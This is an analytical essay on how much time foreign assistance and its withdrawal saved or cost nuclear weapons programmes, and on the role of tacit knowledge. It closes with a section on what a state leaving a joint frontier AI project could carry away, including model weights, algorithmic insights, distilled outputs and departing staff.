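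The porous barriers in the Lanzhou plant allow a rough estimate of the time saved. China's own factory did not make acceptable barriers until January 1967. Without the barriers in the Soviet machines, China could hardly have begun enriching uranium until about three years later, even if it had designed and built the rest of the plant on time. Plutonium would not have been quicker, because the Jiuquan reactor started up only in October 1966. China might have developed barriers faster if it had needed them sooner, but it would also have lacked Soviet plant designs and training, so three years is probably a low estimate.

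Hymans's account of the Cultural Revolution could push the estimate much higher. Hymans argues that if China had not built its bomb before the Cultural Revolution began in 1966, it probably still would not have had one ten years later, because the leadership would have sent its best nuclear scientists to work on farms. This did happen to scientists on the nuclear submarine project. If Hymans is right, three years of Soviet help could have saved China more than ten. But China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, a year into the Cultural Revolution, so its weapon designers could evidently still work.

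The claim of a 15-year delay looks too high, but anything from three to ten years is plausible. Soviet aid probably saved China more time than China lost when the aid was withdrawn.

### Dimona

France's plutonium plant at Marcoule offers a rough comparison for Israel's. It began separating plutonium about four years after construction started. Israel began building at Dimona around early 1958, and its reprocessing plant was ready about seven years later, around 1965. President Charles de Gaulle's 1960 order could therefore account for a delay of at most three years. Israel would probably have been slower anyway, because it had a much smaller industry and was building in secret, partly underground.

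The delay may also have been close to zero. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) describes no break in French help in 1960, and has Israel assembling its first weapon "after seven full years of sustained French assistance". Kroenig also writes that France supplied a weapon design and let Israelis observe its tests, but Goldschmidt and Finkelstein knew of neither, so those claims are doubtful. French workers did keep working at Dimona after the order, however, which makes the lower half of the range more likely.

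French aid had clearly saved Israel time before that. In 1958, according to Kroenig, Israel's nuclear programme was only an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor at Nahal Soreq. American inspectors estimated that Israel would need two or three years to build a reprocessing plant and make a bomb on its own, which suggests that French help with that one plant saved a couple of years.

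| State | Time from decision to bomb | Likely delay from the cutoff | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5 years 9 months | 1 to 2½ years | Money, steel and staff were also short |
| France | 5 to 6 years | 0 to 2 years | The government did not want a bomb until about 1955 |
| China | 9 years 9 months | 1 to 3 years | Famine and late construction |
| Israel | About 9 years | 0 to 3 years | French workers stayed after the order |

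### Programmes that lost a supplier and stopped

These delays are short, but people study these four states because they all built a bomb. A state that lost its partner and gave up would have an infinite delay, though it would not be in the table.

All seven projects on Hymans's list that began before 1970 succeeded, after an average of about seven years. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded when Hymans wrote, after an average of about 17 years. The four cases are all in the early group, where projects succeeded with or without a partner. The list leaves out states that explored a project but never committed to one, so the early group's perfect record depends partly on how Hymans defined a project.

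Several later programmes also lost foreign help.

| State | Foreign help with fissile material | Length of project | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A French reprocessing plant, ordered but never built | 8 years | Gave up under American pressure |
| Taiwan | French help with reprocessing from 1975 | On and off until 1988 | Gave up under American pressure |
| Pakistan | France from 1974, China from 1981 | 18 years | First weapon around 1990 |
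| Iraq | Italian help with reprocessing from 1976 | 9 years | Ended by the 1991 Gulf War |
| Libya | Pakistani enrichment technology and a weapon design from 1997 | 33 years | Gave up in 2003 |

South Korea dropped the French plant in 1976. Washington could threaten to end the alliance that protected it from North Korea, which South Korea valued more than the plant. Taiwan also depended on the United States for its security. It gave way in the 1970s, resumed some of the work, and had to close the programme in 1988 after a senior nuclear scientist defected to the Americans. In both cases the United States cut off supplies, but it also demanded that the work stop and checked that it had.

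Threats may not fully explain why states give up nuclear programmes. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) argues that lasting peacetime commitments do more than coercion to persuade them. South Korea fits either explanation, since the American threat worked only because South Korea had an American commitment to lose.

Pakistan lost a supplier and still finished its programme, so it resembles the four earlier cases most closely. France pulled out of the reprocessing plant in 1978, also under American pressure. By then Pakistan had started on a different route to fissile material, uranium enrichment, using centrifuge designs that the metallurgist A. Q. Khan had brought home from the Netherlands. China then replaced France as supplier, providing highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design. According to Kroenig, Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully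 working.

Libya, by contrast, had been trying to build a bomb for 27 years before it received enrichment technology from Pakistan, and it still had none when that help ended in 2002. It had a weapon design, but this was of little use without a working plant to enrich uranium. In 2003 it agreed with the United States and Britain to dismantle the programme.

If we add these five states to the original four, five of nine programmes that lost foreign help went on to build a bomb. Nine cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the programmes lost their help in very different ways. But the four failures show that a state does not always finish once it has learned something from a partner.

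### What the statistics can and cannot say about help

Political scientists have tried to get round the small number of cases by comparing every country in every year. Kroenig's study covers 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. It defines *sensitive nuclear assistance* as helping to design or build a weapon, supplying a significant quantity of weapon-grade material, or helping with a plant that could produce such material. Research reactors, training exchanges and uranium mining do not count.

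Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates how likely a state without the bomb is to get one in a given year. Sensitive assistance raised that likelihood by 711 percent, to about eight times the level for an otherwise similar state. Some of this increase may arise because suppliers prefer to help states that already want a bomb, so Kroenig ran the model again on only the 18 states with a weapons programme. The increase fell to 338 percent, or a little over four times the level without assistance. A further test, which matched states that got help with similar ones that didn't, produced an even larger effect than the first estimate.

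The direction of the result is more convincing than its size. Twelve states received sensitive assistance, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had a bomb by 2000. The result held when Kroenig dropped each of those three in turn. But given the standard error, assistance could have made a state with a programme anywhere from about 1.1 to 17 times as likely to get the bomb. Domestic industry mattered more than foreign help. States that made their own steel and had a large electricity supply were about thirty times as likely to get the bomb as states that did not.

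The study also cannot measure the effect of a cutoff, because it records whether a state has *ever* received sensitive assistance. China therefore counts as a helped state in 1964, just as it did in 1959. Britain and France count as states that got no such help, despite their scientists' wartime work at Los Alamos and Montreal.

Some of the examples also don't fully fit the argument. Kroenig cites Egypt as a state that failed after suppliers turned it down, but the study's own list includes French help with Egyptian reprocessing from 1980.

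Others have studied civilian help, which is much more common. Fuhrmann, in *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, argues that it makes states more willing to start a weapons programme, because it creates a group of trained scientists and a nuclear bureaucracy, and also makes them more likely to get the bomb. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, agrees that civilian programmes make a bomb technically easier but finds that this rarely decides the outcome. States with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek a bomb or, if they did seek one, to succeed.

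Miller's explanation is political. A state with power reactors attracts inspectors and foreign intelligence services, and it can lose more from sanctions. *Supply to Deny*, an article in the Journal of Global Security Studies, similarly argues that studies of nuclear assistance draw attention away from how supply has helped prevent proliferation. Alexander Montgomery, one of the critics Miller lists, goes further and argues that assistance can impede a programme.

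These findings are compatible if help gives a state knowledge and equipment while also giving the supplier influence. Kroenig studied the help that adds most to a state's ability to make a bomb, while Miller studied programmes that usually come with safeguards and other conditions. Neither study shows what happens when a supplier uses its influence, and the individual histories are still better evidence for that.

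### Whether management explains the failures

Hymans thinks the later projects failed mainly because governments ran them badly. The early ones succeeded because scientists and engineers controlled their own work and took technical decisions on technical grounds. In many later projects, rulers with few institutions to restrain them set arbitrary demands, promoted flatterers and divided the staff.

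Iraq is Hymans's main example of failure. Hymans estimates that it spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade, less than the "many billions" other sources give, and it produced no highly enriched uranium. It had a small stock of enriched uranium from France and Russia, but a crash effort to turn this into a bomb in 1990 made almost no progress. During the war that followed, the government ordered its leading nuclear workers to stay in their buildings as human shields.

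China is the harder case for the theory, because Mao was the kind of ruler who should have wrecked a nuclear programme. Hymans credits the programme's success to Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who protected the experts and called himself their servant. The long dispute over the Soviet figure supports this explanation, since nobody ordered the theorists to accept either answer.

*Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), a scholarly discussion of the book, praised it, but Fuhrmann wanted more attention to other explanations, and Gaurav Kampani doubted that the evidence tied the failures to meddling leaders. Managers are also easier to call brilliant once their project has succeeded.

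The Non-Proliferation Treaty also came into force in 1970, but Hymans considers it an insufficient explanation because inspections were weak until the early 1990s and Iraq hid a huge programme from them. That argument works well for Iraq, but less well for South Korea and Taiwan, where American pressure stopped the work before anyone could see whether the managers were any good.

### What separated the finishers

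The programmes that finished usually had either a nearly complete plant or another supplier when their partner left. China had most of the machines at Lanzhou, Israel had a French company still at work, Britain had Canada as a supplier, and Pakistan turned to China. By contrast, South Korea had only a contract for its reprocessing plant when it lost it. France is a partial exception, since it had to build its plants itself, but it was already industrialised and had plenty of time.

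The countries that finished also had governments that still wanted the bomb when it became more expensive. China fed its nuclear workers during a famine, and Britain refused an American offer of ready-made bombs because it wanted its own. Both had powerful allies, so dependence on an ally does not by itself stop a programme. An ally can stop one only if it is willing to risk the alliance, as the United States was with South Korea, and the government believes this.

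Management probably matters most when a state has both the equipment and the will, as Iraq did. Retained knowledge explains much less about which states finished, since South Korea and Taiwan still had their trained scientists and engineers when they gave up their programmes.

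## How much bomb knowledge lives in people

South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes while they still had trained scientists, so skilled people alone are not enough to produce a bomb. It is less clear whether a state needs experienced people at all. By the 1960s a great deal of nuclear physics was in print, and an American weapons laboratory tested whether someone could design a bomb from published sources.

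### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked two young physicists to design an atomic bomb without using any secrets. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after analysts' worries about which "Nth country" would get the bomb next. David Dobson had a new doctorate from Berkeley, and David Pipkorn had one from Illinois. Robert Selden, from Wisconsin, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. According to the National Security Archive, the laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three, with the physicists working part-time.

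The physicists' bomb had to have a "militarily significant" yield and be something a small country could build in small numbers. They could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) adds that when they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back. Everything they sent the supervising committee also had to be in writing. The managers feared that the physicists would learn something from an expert's raised eyebrow that they could not find in the library.

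The physicists chose to design a plutonium bomb partly because they found it a more interesting problem, although they could have finished a uranium one much sooner. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. The design was ready by the end of 1966, and the physicists held a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They believed their bomb would work without a real test, but they saw no way to design a hydrogen bomb without one.

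Dobson and Selden then spent months briefing government agencies before anyone told them how they had done. James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, said their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that the design was so good. The reviewers' calculations, made with computer programs the physicists could not use, differed from two of the physicists' figures, and the reviewers thought confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein suspects the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most. Records that the National Security Archive published in 2025 are more favourable. Frank told official audiences that the experiment had been a success, and a State Department notice called the design "workable". Frank was not a neutral judge, though.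 The bomb would probably have exploded, but nobody outside the government can say how powerfully because most of the technical pages are still secret.

The result also depended on who took part. When someone asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank said no, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. A real Nth country also wouldn't have had Livermore designers to calculate its test results.

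Nautilus concludes that access to fissile material, not scientific know-how, limited the spread of the bomb. The experiment supports this only for weapon design, because the physicists did not have to work out how to make plutonium. An appendix to their report estimated that a reactor and processing plants to produce 50 kilograms of plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, including fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. The experiment did not test whether those people could get the know-how they would also have needed from a library.

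The physicists did not build anything either. Wellerstein points out that a programme also has to shape the materials and assemble the device without killing its workers.

### What weapon designers told two sociologists

The most influential case for tacit knowledge is MacKenzie and Spinardi's 1995 article, which introduced the idea of "uninventing" the bomb. MacKenzie reprinted it as a chapter in *Knowing Machines* (1996). The article draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, who discussed how they worked but revealed no secret designs.

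The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines. One of them thought these programs explained 95 percent of the physics at best, and sometimes only half. The designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the test yield came within 25 percent of it. They relied on judgement for the rest, including which approximations to trust. For each type of weapon, Livermore's designers in the late 1980s also answered 150 to 200 queries a month about whether a nicked or scratched part was still usable.

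A newcomer with the right physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another designer had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but could not, explaining that it was "too dynamic."

Much of the judgement was shared within groups. Younger designers learned by working beside older ones, and no design went into production until colleagues had examined it closely for flaws. A designer who left would therefore have taken away only part of the laboratory's knowledge.

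MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge a weakness in these interviews. The laboratories were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, so their staff had a reason to say that only experienced people and more testing could keep the weapons reliable. The staff also worked mainly on compact modern warheads, in which a small error can ruin the result. A first bomb can be larger and tolerate more error. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what it takes to maintain an advanced arsenal than of what a new nuclear state needs.

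### Copying a bomb from documents

The history of the bomb's spread is more relevant to a new nuclear state. If documents were enough, a programme that had them could have skipped most of the work. Planners often expected there to be little work.

| Programme | Staff expected at first | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 43 in a plan of late 1942 | About 3,000 technical staff by 1945 |
| Soviet weapon design centre | 70 | Many times that number |
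| British atomic programme | Fewer than 400 in a plan of November 1944 | More than 5,000 by early 1952, over 1,000 of them on weapons |

The Soviet figure is the most informative, because the designers already had Klaus Fuchs's description of the American bomb. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, later said that Soviet scientists still "had to do all the same calculations and experiments". But secrecy may explain this as much as tacit knowledge does, since only Khariton and a few trusted colleagues saw the papers and most of the staff could not have copied them. A large staff also shows only that there was a lot of work, some of which could have been written down and passed on.

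Besides notes, the British had Los Alamos veterans, who wrote a working manual from memory. They hoped to reproduce the American bomb without repeating the research. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that the veterans could list the parts clearly but often did not know how to make them.

Even so, Britain took longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb, which counts against the view that personal experience matters most. Money and priority seem to have mattered more than experience at Los Alamos.

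Livermore itself is another example. When it opened in 1952, its staff could read the documents from Los Alamos, but they deliberately tried new designs instead of copying old ones. Their first two bombs, tested in 1953, failed, and one did not even knock down the tower that held it. Dennis takes this as a sign that well-trained people with full access to secret papers can still fail, but the failures are weak evidence about whether Livermore could have copied an existing bomb.

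Pakistan may be a better example. Dennis cites press reports that in 1982 China gave it bomb blueprints and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons, but thinks this did little to speed up the programme. Pakistan had its first weapon around 1990. If the reports are right, it still needed about eight years after receiving a design and the material, though it may also have held back for political reasons.

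MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded in the mid-1990s that all the foreign programmes that had tested a bomb by then seemed to have succeeded at the first attempt. This counts against the whole argument, because if design depended heavily on skills that only the Americans had, more of these tests should have failed. North Korea's first test, in 2006, broke the pattern by yielding less than a kiloton.

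### Whether the bomb could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about uninvention starts from the point that tacit knowledge, unlike textbooks, lasts only as long as people practise it and teach successors. If every state stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for about two generations, the last experienced designers would die without having trained anyone. A state that later wanted a bomb would still have the drawings and the physics, but relearning the skills might be as hard as developing them the first time. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare this to archaeologists who have taught themselves to make Stone Age flint tools but cannot be sure they use the original makers' methods.

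By 2000 the United States no longer knew how to make a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that it needed to refurbish old warheads. Reverse engineering it took five years and $92 million. The country lost this skill while its nuclear weapons programme was still running, but a rich government that wanted the skill back could recover it.

The authors limit their claim in three ways. A later state would know that a bomb is possible and roughly how hard it is to make. Civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons would keep many related skills alive. And there might be a simpler way to make a crude bomb. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they accepted that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, as South Africa did to some extent. With these limits, "uninvented" means closer to "slow and expensive to bring back".

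Dennis, writing for American intelligence analysts in 2013, took a similar view, calling the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" and not a show stopper. Dennis saw the delay as useful because it gives other governments time for diplomacy or sanctions. Tacit knowledge also affects how analysts judge a programme. Western agencies assumed that Iraq would start where other states had left off, but it was rebuilding the electromagnetic machines the Americans had used in the Second World War. Dennis blames this mistake on the agencies' poor understanding of how skilled the Iraqis were.

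Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, examines what would make it hard for a disarmed state to rearm. Ritchie describes a weapons programme as a combination of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for, all of which people have to maintain. Ritchie also borrows a distinction between "weak" and "strong" decline. In weak decline, production stops but everything else stays in place, so the state can restart easily. In strong decline, the plants are gone, the skilled people have left and nobody remembers how the parts fitted together. Organisations lose knowledge as people retire or change careers, data go missing and records disappear when their owners die.

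Ritchie's main example is the United States in the 1990s. After the Cold War, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, a nuclear career in the armed forces became less attractive, and the laboratories lost experienced staff. The government eventually stepped in to reverse this, so the decline remained the weak kind.

Ritchie admits that the larger argument is speculative, because no long-established nuclear state has disarmed, though South Africa comes closest. Ritchie also thinks that a state determined to rebuild its weapons, whatever the time and cost, could probably do so.

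### What this means for a cutoff

If skill matters this much, documents alone are less useful to a former partner than they seem. China is the clearest of the four cases. Its designers had notes from Soviet lectures but nobody to ask about the figure that did not match. Britain's engineers needed a visit from American specialists to correct the layout of their reactors. France fits less well, since it seems to have learned a good deal from published American data. But Bertrand Goldschmidt and his colleagues had already handled plutonium, so they could probably learn more from a paper than a beginner could.

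The same skill makes trained people very hard to recall. France is the best example, because General Groves saw no way to keep its scientists from taking their knowledge to Paris except to confine them. The British veterans of Los Alamos also took their experience home, though each had learned mainly what his own job taught him. By the time the Soviet specialists left China, the people they had taught could train others. The Israeli case adds little, because too little is known about who learned what in France.

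After 1991 the United States tried to keep Soviet weapons scientists from selling their skills to other states by paying them to do peaceful work. The exodus it feared never happened. But Carrigan points out that the programmes did little to monitor who was coming to Russia to learn, and by 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

None of the four cases shows unused skill fading, because all four states put their people to work. France had the longest gap, about sixteen years between Goldschmidt's first work on plutonium in Chicago and the opening of the Marcoule extraction plant, but its chemists were separating plutonium again by 1949. The most likely loss was in Britain, where scientists' skills in electromagnetic enrichment probably faded. They had fuller wartime access to that method than to any other, but the British bomb programme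 did not use it.

This know-how fades only if the work itself stops for a long time. American pressure stopped the work in South Korea and Taiwan, but Taiwan, which gave way in the 1970s, was still able to resume some of it later. If a supplier only withholds its help, the other side's scientists keep their skills and learn new ones by working on the problems the supplier used to solve for them.

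## 2023 to 2026: What a departing member could carry out of a frontier AI project

The scientists who left Los Alamos and Montreal took home what they remembered and, in a few cases, notes. A member leaving a frontier AI project, which trains the most capable models of its day, could also take the finished model, because it is a computer file.

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, divided AI companies' secrets into the models themselves and the inputs used to make them (algorithms, data and hardware). Toner, an OpenAI board member until 2023, was warning about theft, but a partner's staff would work with much the same things. They would also use the project's code, read its experiment records, gain practical skill and have help from the model.

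| Part | Size | Can a person remember it? | Would anyone notice a copy? | What else a state needs to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Several terabytes | No | Perhaps, while the file is leaving | Chips to run the model |
| Training and deployment code | Probably gigabytes at most | Only how it is organised | Less likely than with weights | Similar chips, and engineers who can adapt the code |
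| Training data | Trillions of words | Only the sources and the rules for choosing them | Perhaps, if someone copies all of it | Compute and a training method |
| Algorithmic insights | Often a few sentences each | Yes | Not if they leave in someone's head | Compute to test and apply them |
| Records of failed experiments | Long logs, short conclusions | The main conclusions | Only if someone copies the logs | Research of its own to guide |
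| Skill in running large training runs | Not a file | Yes, though hard to write down | No | A large computing cluster |
| Access to the model | Nothing to carry | No | The project can log every use | The project's permission |

### Files and findings

The weights are the most valuable item and the easiest to use. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an *open-weight* model, meaning anyone can download its weights. It has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and takes about six hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. As Toner points out, whoever gets such a file has the model's abilities without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. They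 can also modify it.

A project that monitors its outgoing traffic might notice a transfer that large. But in April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to American laboratories. That is about the size of a leading model, though Mercor may have had weaker security than a frontier laboratory. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. A joint project would have that help, but a member's staff might not need to break in. Once a copy is in another country, the project would probably learn of it only if someone talked or used the model openly.

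The code is much smaller than the weights, so a copy is easier to hide. But it is harder to use elsewhere, because much of it exists to spread work across thousands of particular chips. An engineer couldn't recite the code but could probably write a similar system faster the second time.

Most of the raw text in a training set comes from the internet, so anyone can collect it again. It is harder to reproduce the selection of that text, or the examples and rankings that companies pay people to create. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. Companies that give away their weights evidently still think the recipe is worth keeping secret, although some may also fear copyright claims.

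Algorithmic insights are the smallest items on the list. Toner says they are often a few sentences long and that researchers frequently carry them in their heads from one employer to another. Moonshot published one before releasing Kimi K3. A neural network normally adds together the outputs of its earlier layers, but Moonshot's researchers let the network vary how much it takes from each block of layers. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that, in their experiments, this gave the same performance for 20 percent less training compute. On a run that uses $100 million of computing, that would save $20 million. If Moonshot had kept the idea secret, one departing researcher could have taken it to another employer.

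Records of failures are valuable because experiments cost so much. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that AI laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments. Even the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which can copy a lot from others, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A list of what the leaders had tried without success could save a follower some of that expense. The list would go out of date, though, because a method that fails on a small model may work on a larger one.

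### How far behind the open models are

If companies that were never partners can match the leaders within months, a departing member's copy gives it only a few months' advantage. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag between open-weight and closed models in days. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted back from the public release of the weights to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

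Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The flagship releases that Raschka lists, going back to 2024, were roughly two to six months behind when they came out.

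Other measures mostly give longer gaps. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. In September Mozilla estimated 4.4 months, using data from the research organisation METR on the length of tasks each model can complete. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months in October.

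*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of test questions and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public, but by eight to ten when they are private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the shortest estimates probably understate the lag.

On these figures, a copy of the best public model would put its holder two to ten months ahead of what anyone can download. The advantage could be larger for a member of a joint project, because laboratories may have better models that they have not released, which Raschka's method cannot count. The size of the advantage also depends on whether companies keep releasing model weights, and Epoch AI notes that Alibaba and Meta have wavered over this.

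The lag is also a poor guide to how fast a medium-sized state could build such a model itself, because Moonshot and its rivals had large computing clusters and experienced staff. A state without these resources could download the finished model but could not have built it.

### Methods that others rediscovered

Some methods spread even when their inventors publish little. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and several laboratories had their own within months, including the Chinese company DeepSeek with R1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though Epoch calls its figure for o1 speculative. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes DeepSeek as faster to move to reasoning models than many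 American companies.

Part of the explanation may be that other laboratories learn what is possible from the first success, an effect Epoch AI compares to the four-minute mile. Once they know that a method exists, they can concentrate on finding it instead of dividing their effort among many guesses. A state leaving a joint project would know of every method the project had used, including those the project had never announced.

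Epoch AI still doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of the compute. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. Leaders also copy followers, especially those that publish. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. This is consistent with followers copying quickly but never quite catching up.

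R1 may not be a clear example of independent rediscovery, because American agencies claim that DeepSeek also trained its models on the outputs of American models.

### Learning from a model's answers

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. CNAS (2026) explains that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask the other model and how often. Companies regularly distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against the owner's terms.

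Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February. In June it told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges in about two months, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). By September it had attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

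How much the followers gained is much less clear. In a joint September 2026 advisory, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation "the critical core" of six Chinese companies' work. Toner told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason they kept up. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of the first three campaigns "very mixed". Tian Feng, a Chinese expert whom Chen and Zhang (2026) quote in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, sees the accusations as an attempt to hold China back.

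The agencies say that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Epoch AI's records show that those two models were not released until August and September 2025. The campaigns themselves are well attested, since Anthropic could see the traffic, but outsiders have little evidence of how the data affected the models trained on it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) similarly notes that the disclosures do not measure how important distillation is to China's AI sector.

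Published experiments give a rough idea of how much ability can be transferred by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. DeepSeek's R1 scored 97.3 percent on a mathematics test called MATH, while a smaller model trained on its answers scored 94.3 percent and a tiny one 83.9 percent. On AIME, a harder mathematics test, the tiny model scored only 28.9 percent against R1's 79.8. Epoch AI concludes that distillation might cut the compute a follower needs several times over, though it considers the evidence patchy. Distilling R1 takes only about four billion tokens, or word fragments, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

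A distilled model still needs further training. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), written at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils, argues that training on another model's answers mainly gives a model a good start. The large gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on tasks whose results a computer can check. The timing of Kimi K3 fits this. The agencies say Moonshot trained K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5, which had been public for only about five weeks when Moonshot announced K3, so the data probably went into the later stages of training.

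Laboratories that learn from another developer's model could also replace it with a different one. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that losing access to American models would set back the laboratories that rely on them only temporarily. Some American companies already learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

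Researchers from a member of a joint project could save the model's answers during normal work, without needing fake accounts. These might include the step-by-step reasoning that the Chinese companies worked to extract. The project could cut off access in a day, but it could not delete what the researchers had saved. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A project could hardly do this to a partner without ruining the partner's legitimate research.

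### What departing staff take with them

The evidence on tacit skill in AI is mostly indirect, and there is less of it than MacKenzie and Spinardi gathered by interviewing bomb designers. Epoch AI stresses that followers take a long time to work out which ideas succeed in practice, even after a method is known. Followers also have to build the training tasks and software for reinforcement learning, which they can't get by copying a model's answers.

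Interconnects attributes Moonshot's Kimi K3 to good execution in areas that everyone already knew mattered, such as data, algorithms and tools, with far fewer resources than the American leaders had. Amazon may be an example of the reverse, since it is one of the world's largest cloud-computing companies but its Ergo model was about three months further behind than Kimi K3. If chips and published papers were enough, Amazon should have done at least as well as Moonshot. But Amazon may have put less effort into an open-weight model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

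Pay is another indirect sign. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as those at DeepSeek when adjusted for the cost of living. But companies may be paying more for talent than for anything learned at a previous employer. Epoch AI reports that researchers often move from richer laboratories to poorer ones, such as from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI, and also the other way. It does not count these moves, so its report cannot show how much knowledge they spread.

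Companies increasingly sue over departing staff. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute this to fierce competition for engineers and the limited legal protection otherwise available for AI technology. The suits have had mixed results.

Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its secrets through former xAI employees, including the engineer Xuechen Li. A federal judge dismissed the case on 15 June 2026. She found xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI had already revised its complaint once and that the judge gave it no further chance. She ruled on whether xAI had a plausible case against OpenAI and did not settle what Li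 or anyone else remembered.

Apple sued OpenAI the following month. The Irish Times' *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft* (2026) reports that Apple alleged a former employee had kept a company laptop and used a login flaw to download dozens of confidential hardware files. In August, Apple said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. These are allegations, and they concern hardware, not model training.

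In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking large volumes of confidential information, much of it about Google's AI chips. Toner calls this the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

In both Ding's case and Apple's, copying the material left traces. A researcher who remembers a training method and uses it at a new job leaves no such trace, and xAI's failure suggests that it is hard to hold the new employer responsible. If the new employer is a foreign government, the former partner would probably not even get a hearing.

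### When AI systems do much of the work

By late 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of the research. As Toner notes, some of the models companies use for this work are unreleased.

An engineer who supervises AI systems knows what the code is for and how its parts fit together, but may never have worked out the details. Those details are in the code and in the logs of the AI's work, which can show what it tried, which errors came up and what fixed them. Human engineers rarely write all that down. Know-how that used to be tacit therefore becomes explicit, and a member that leaves with only its people takes less of it.

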